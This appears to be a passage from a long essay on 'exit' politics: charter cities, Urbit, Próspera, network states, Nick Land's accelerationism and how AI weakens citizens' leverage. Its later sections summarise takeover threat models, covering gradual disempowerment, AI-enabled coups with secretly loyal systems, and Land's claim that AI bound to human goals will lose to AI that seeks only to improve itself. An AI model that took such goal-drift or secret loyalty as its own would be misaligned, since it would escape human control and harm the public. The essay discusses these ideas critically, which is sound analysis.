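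The government of the Caribbean island of Nevis is short of revenue and is considering a semi-autonomous, tax-free zone. At the end of November, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *The island that gave America a founding father* that the island's leaders were weighing, but had not yet approved, a $1 billion deal with Olivier Janssens, a Belgian multimillionaire and early promoter of Bitcoin. His companies would develop the zone on nearly 12% of the territory.

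"Freedom cities" would bring the idea to the United States. Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to build new cities on federal land, and network-state promoters took up the plan, hoping for special economic zones with lighter regulation. In 2025 Próspera's head of growth told The Point that he hoped to have legislation drafted by the end of the year. Promoters also flew to Mar-a-Lago with proposals. Srinivasan had hoped in 2013 to make such lobbying unnecessary.

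Anselmi (2025), in *Trump’s “Freedom Cities” Are a Devious Scam*, compares the plan to the old company towns, where the employer owned the houses. This matters for exit because a worker whose employer is also the landlord has to give up a home to leave a job. If the employer also writes the local rules, the worker can escape them only by giving up both.

### Exit without territory

Yarvin tried to make exit possible through software. In 2002 he began work on Urbit, a network in which each user runs a personal server instead of relying on companies such as Google. His company Tlön developed it with money from Thiel's Founders Fund, and he left the company in 2019.

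Smith and Burrows studied how Urbit distributes power. Its addresses form a hierarchy, with 256 "galaxies" at the top, 65,280 "stars" below them and about four billion "planets" for ordinary users. Users who dislike their star can move their planet to another, but every planet has to belong to a star. Galaxy owners form the network's senate. Tlön, its employees and the project's own organisation held about 71% of the galaxies, and Yarvin personally held 24. Smith and Burrows conclude that exit is the only constitutional right and that planet owners have no democratic voice.

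Urbit's design makes it easy to change stars, whereas Yarvin could not promise the residents of San Francisco that leaving would be easy. But the same small group controls the senate whichever star a user moves to. Moving between stars therefore puts no pressure on the owners of the whole network, as in Hirschman's case of firms that decline together. Users can also leave Urbit altogether, which is easy because so few people depend on it.

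Smith and Burrows doubt that Urbit will succeed but think it matters anyway. They use "hyperstition", Land's term for an idea that helps to make itself true, to argue that projects such as Urbit and seasteading attract money and followers to the politics of exit even when they fail. Urbit carries out Yarvin's ideas, because he wrote it, but it began a decade before Land's essay, so it cannot owe its design to Land.

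In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) share Srinivasan's faith in blockchains and his wish to replace the nation state, but they don't want to found new states. They call the nation state a technology of 1648, about as old as the mechanical adding machine. They propose replacing it with "blockchain communities", which would keep public records that no official can alter and use computer programs to carry out some agreements automatically. They question whether such communities need territory, diplomatic recognition or a national identity.

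This removes the hardest of Srinivasan's steps, but leaves people subject to much of what they want to exit. A community without land can manage its own money and records, but its members still pay tax and obey the police where they live. In Hope and Ludlow's own example, a gold mine needs someone to record who owns it, settle disputes over it, guard it and maintain the road. They are right that private firms could do all of this, and that it would still be governance. A blockchain can keep the record of ownership, but somebody still has to use physical force to remove a trespasser.

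### The people who make room

In 2013 Srinivasan promised an experiment that would not affect anyone who preferred the existing system. Próspera has not met that condition. IPG Journal's *Die Freiheit der Reichen* objects that technology billionaires are using Latin America to make their own rules without democratic control. Flores (2026) argues in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, that the case shows that the law punishes only the weak.

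The founders reply that they buy land from willing sellers and bring jobs to places that need them. Brimen has promised the people of Crawfish Rock that the company will not expropriate their land. Próspera can also argue that an elected Congress passed the law it relied on, and that few people would invest in a country whose next government could cancel every promise. But the same Congress had first dismissed the judges who stood in the way, which weakens that argument. A fifty-year guarantee also binds people who were too young to vote when the government gave it.

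Srinivasan has not always kept to the promise. In a 2023 podcast he described a "tech Zionism" in which technology workers would take control of parts of San Francisco. This would be the opposite of exit, because other people already live there. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, calls the proposal an "apartheid network state".

In *Notes on old religion for new network sovereigns*, Schneider objects to exclusive ownership itself. He prefers "non-exclusive sovereignties", forms of belonging that claim no monopoly over people or land. Somebody could belong to both an online community and a town, and have a say in each. Most of what Srinivasan describes in his first three steps would fit this quite well, though it would not satisfy a founder who wants to set taxes.

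A second objection is that only mobile people can use exit. Srinivasan answers that new technology always starts with the rich and then gets cheaper, as mobile phones did, and that people can opt out in small ways without moving. But phones got cheaper because factories could make more of them, while the main obstacle to moving abroad is often getting permission to enter, which mass production can't make easier. Remote work does help some people, mostly those who already work on a screen. The Network School selects its students, and Srinivasan, its founder, has written that people respected by established institutions are less suitable.

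The projects also depend on the states they hope to escape. The Network School needs Malaysia's tax zone, freedom cities need American legislation, and Próspera needed the Honduran Congress and now needs an international tribunal. Srinivasan accepts this more openly than Land does. "They have aircraft carriers; we don't", he said in 2013, which is why his plan ends in negotiation. But a government that grants a zone or recognises a state can later reverse its decision, as the Honduran Congress did in 2022.

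## Land, accelerationists and the control of advanced AI

Land was writing about artificial intelligence almost twenty years before "The Dark Enlightenment". In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from human resources. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, which draws on an interview from autumn 2025, argues that he still believes much the same.

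### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. One corrects change, as a thermostat does when it returns a room to a set temperature. The other amplifies change, and Land argues that capitalism works this way. Commerce pays for industry, better industry makes new commerce possible, and each round is bigger than the last. In his account, this circuit has no purpose beyond its own growth. It has needed people to work, invent and buy, but Land calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master". On this view, advanced AI is the stage at which the circuit no longer needs people.

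The theory gives Land another reason to oppose democracy. According to Compact, he wrote in the 1990s of a "human security system" that held capitalism back, and by 2013 he had given that role to the Cathedral. "The Dark Enlightenment" mostly criticises democracy as wasteful, but in his writing on AI he objects mainly that democracy holds capitalism back.

The kind of feedback Land describes exists, since profits from computer chips pay for better chips. But he reaches his conclusion partly by definition. Anything that keeps accelerating society, he writes, will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". A government research programme that sped up technology would therefore count as capital too, and no evidence could prove him wrong. Growth that feeds on itself also doesn't require intelligence. An epidemic grows this way until it runs out of people to infect. Land assumes but doesn't show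 that capitalism could keep growing without human customers.

### Can a superintelligence keep human goals?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only goal might therefore be to make paperclips. Bostrom meant this as a warning, but it also leaves some hope, because an AI could in principle have goals that suit people. Land rejects the thesis in several posts in *Xenosystems*.

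Land relies on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's list of things that help with nearly any goal, such as continuing to exist and acquiring resources. Omohundro regarded them as means, but Land thinks they are the only real ends, and that every other value in nature began as an exaggerated version of one of them.

He also changes a well-known thought experiment. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill, and he refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that anyone who refuses this pill values something above intelligence, and will lose to someone who takes it. By the same argument, an AI tied to human goals would lose to one whose only goal was to improve its own mind.

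Omohundro's list does little to support Land's argument. A means is useful only to an agent that wants something else, so the list presupposes the final goals that Land wants to get rid of. An AI that wanted paperclips would also have good reason to make itself more intelligent, and it could gather resources for years before making any paperclips. It would fall behind a rival only when it began to spend those resources, and by then it might not have a rival. Gandhi also has options that Land leaves out, such as taking a smaller dose or looking for a safer pill. Even if the more intelligent side does win, its victory doesn't show that its values were better.

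Land has a better point about evolution. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception, so a created thing may not share its maker's purpose. AI safety researchers cite the same example as a reason to work harder on controlling AI. But Land predicts a drift toward intelligence for its own sake, while the goals of people who have fewer children have mostly drifted toward love, comfort or a career.

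### Who leaves whom

In Land's 2012 essay, residents can escape bad governments by leaving, but in his writing on AI, intelligence leaves humanity behind and moving elsewhere protects nobody. A family that moves from one company-state to another gains little if AI has replaced human workers in both. A patchwork of competing states could make the problem worse, because a state that restrained AI would lose investment to its neighbours, giving each state a reason to relax its rules.

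Land may see no contradiction here. He says accelerationism has only ever been about "deterritorialization", a term he takes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari for a process that escapes whatever contains it. Free movement between states weakens political control whether or not it helps the people who move. But the only protection residents of a company-state had was their ability to leave, and under his theory of AI, leaving would give them little protection.

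In October 2025 Land told Sobchak, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it" (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*). Hirschman's loyal members stay in an organisation because they hope to improve it, whereas Land offers people neither a way out nor any hope of changing anything.

### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, is the clearest documented case of Land's influence. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine", meaning markets and technology that drive each other upwards. He also lists Land among more than fifty "patron saints", along with Bertrand Russell, Paul Romer and the fictional John Galt.

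Andreessen borrows Land's idea of a techno-capital machine, but he writes that "It serves us" and insists that humans will always be the masters of technology. He argues on economic grounds that technology lowers prices, which leaves people with more to spend, and that because their wants are endless, there will always be work for them. This assumes that people will remain worth hiring, an assumption Land abandons. Andreessen also wants America and other liberal democracies to be strong, so he adopts neither Land's case against democracy nor his case for leaving it.

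Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and opposes restraints on AI. Two of its founders, writing under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, base it on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of it. They treat life, intelligence, companies and states as products of this tendency, and conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence that sends resources wherever they help civilisation grow. In a footnote, they observe that Land had emphasised the same idea.

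They oppose regulation, arguing that no central authority knows enough to steer such a system and that rules reduce variety. They cite the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. In another footnote, they welcome Srinivasan's network states, which would add variety by competing for members and capital.

But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing, so the theorem doesn't imply that the companies or AIs that spread fastest will be good for people. And people aren't obliged to help a tendency along because it exists in nature. A reader who commented on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

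The founders do not say in the notes what they reject in Land, although Breland, in *Merchants of Death*, reports that e/acc's proponents distance themselves from him. The founders share his lack of attachment to the human body, and Jezos expects minds to move into machines to spread to the stars. But they want consciousness to survive, and they believe that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* therefore calls e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy, in which the market keeps AI from wiping people out, something Land does not promise. The founders give no evidence that consciousness is a competitive advantage, although their hope that it will survive depends largely on this claim.

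The movement may also be smaller than its reputation suggests. *What is up with e/acc*, a blog post, finds very few notable adherents and calls the movement's tenets unclear.

### Land in San Francisco

The *New Yorker* article *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (early 2026) reports on Land's first public appearance in the United States since 2016. Richard Craib, the founder of Numerai, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, flew Land in from Shanghai. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted about a hundred people at a mansion in San Francisco. Yarvin, who had never met Land, also came. The two had little to say to each other on stage.

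Later, a group of mostly young guests gathered around a fire pit to question Land. Many said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney. They kept returning to a line from his 1994 talk "Meltdown": "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct AI towards human ends, and said she felt an urge to make it stop. Land predicted that AI would persuade her to find it more beautiful.

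The report shows that people who build AI are curious about Land and that wealthy founders will pay to meet him, but not that he has affected what their companies do. The reporter found the guests admiring but unsure about the world they were building, and heard little in their questions that sounded right-wing. *Monitoring the Situation #3* by Dell, Boyle and colleagues (2025), a podcast episode in which staff at Andreessen's firm discussed Land, also shows interest in him but not influence on companies. Competition for customers and investors is enough to explain why AI companies hurry, so better evidence of his influence would be a decision, such as releasing a model or dropping a safety test, that somebody involved attributed to his ideas.

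Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the industry and was not in regular contact with anyone there. In his theory, his influence hardly matters, because the process produces the ideas. Compact points out that factions much like the old neoreactionary coalition are now close to power in Washington, and that they got there through voice, by winning an election. Land was less comfortable about politics and admitted that he had not foreseen this.

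### Three meanings of sovereignty over AI

Most governments use "sovereign AI" to mean AI that a country can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers. People also use "sovereignty" for the power of an owner who rules through AI, as the head of a neocameral state might if its police and officials were machines. Land's writing on AI concerns a system that no one controls, not even its owner. A country that frees itself from foreign suppliers may give its president the means to govern without officials, and the president may then lose control of the system.

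National sovereign-AI programmes do not derive from Land's ideas. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces the wish to control data to sources including the rights that Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted since 1998 and a 2010 Chinese white paper on the internet. South Korea objected more specifically that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed, which contradicts the Korean government's position.

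Yew and colleagues are mainly concerned that companies now sell sovereignty as a product. The chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive says every country needs sovereign AI, works with more than ten governments on such projects. Their January 2026 paper compares these deals with the contracts of Western oil companies in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building a modern nation, and hired historians to help tell that story. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over profits with royalty formulas, which kept British control of the oil out of the discussion. Later contracts gave producing countries more formal authority, but many could not examine the companies' operations well enough to use it.

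A buyer of sovereign AI could end up in a similar position. The data centre may be on the buyer's territory while one foreign company supplies the chips and models and trains the engineers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two thirds of the cloud computing market and promote sovereign clouds to European customers. Even so, they can cut off service, and American law can require them to hand over data. A customer that depends on them this heavily can't easily leave.

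Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies bought a resource from their host countries, whereas AI companies offer one. This probably leaves a country that buys AI in a weaker position than an oil producer. Saudi Arabia could eventually take over its oil, but a country that rents its AI can withhold only its business, land, electricity and data. The paper recommends tracing data as a resource and measuring how much technology the suppliers actually transfer.

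### When a ruler no longer needs residents

Exit puts pressure on a ruler only if the people who leave take something valuable with them. If a ruler has an income of 100 units and residents supply 80 of them through their work and taxes, the ruler loses 8 when a tenth of the residents leave. If AI then takes over most of the work and residents supply only 10 of the 100, the ruler loses 1 when the same share leaves.

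In Clark and the Golders' game, automation lowers *L*, the value that the government places on a citizen's presence, so a threat to leave no longer makes the government give way. Suppose a policy would bring the government 5 units and drive away a tenth of the residents. Before automation, the government would drop the policy because the loss of those residents would outweigh the gain. After automation, it would keep the policy because half the residents would have to leave before the loss matched the gain.

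Residents also cost money. If the ruler spends 20 units on services for them, the ruler saves 2 units whenever a tenth of them leave. After automation, that saving exceeds the loss from their departure by 1 unit. The owners of a company-state would then have no reason to close the border, as Land's critics worried they would, and might prefer that people leave.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States and economies have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that incentive weakens, even if nobody plans it and no AI rebels. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has little reason to listen to its citizens. Voice weakens along with exit, because governments have often extended rights to people whose work or military service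 they needed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a faster route to the same weakness. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI could do their work instead, and an army of machines might never change sides the way Romania's army did in 1989. The danger is greatest if the systems are built to obey one leader, if somebody has given them secret loyalties, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones.

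Defenders of exit can reply that AI suppliers and their customers can leave too. Suppose three companies supply the AI that earns the ruler's other 90 units, with each company's AI earning 30. If one company withdraws, the ruler loses 30 units, far more than the residents could take away. Customers can also put pressure on an AI company by leaving if a competitor sells a comparable model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make leaving easier because the developer cannot take the copies back. They would also reduce the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

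This is the best reply, but it moves the power to leave from residents to companies, which may not want to protect them. Open-weight models need chips and electricity, which a ruler can cut off, and they fall behind unless developers keep publishing new ones. Switching does not help if every supplier causes the same harm, as in Hirschman's case of firms that decline together. If the danger is an AI that no one can hold to account, giving more people copies could increase it.

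Skilled employees can still hurt an AI company by resigning, but this may not last. According to the *New Yorker*, Land was particularly taken with Numerai's chief data officer, who was working hard to replace himself with AI. If he succeeds, his resignation will not hurt the fund.

### Voice and closed exits in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used voice while they still had this bargaining power. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Resigning would have done less, because an engineer who moves from one laboratory to another does not slow the industry. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the employees wanted something that would apply to every company, which requires governments.

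The European Union already has some binding powers over AI. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained these powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider could escape the rules by leaving the European market, so they work only while that market is worth more to providers than the freedom to ignore them. Voice, too, therefore depends on having something the other side wants.

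In October China published draft export controls that would restrict the exit of the technology itself. They list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

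The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so people elsewhere who rely on them as an alternative to American companies will depend partly on how Beijing grants those licences. Land moved to Shanghai in the early 2000s, and Sobchak quotes him calling China's mixture of communism and capitalism the greatest engine of development the world has known. If he is right that capital escapes political control, the Chinese government will not be able to enforce these restrictions for long.
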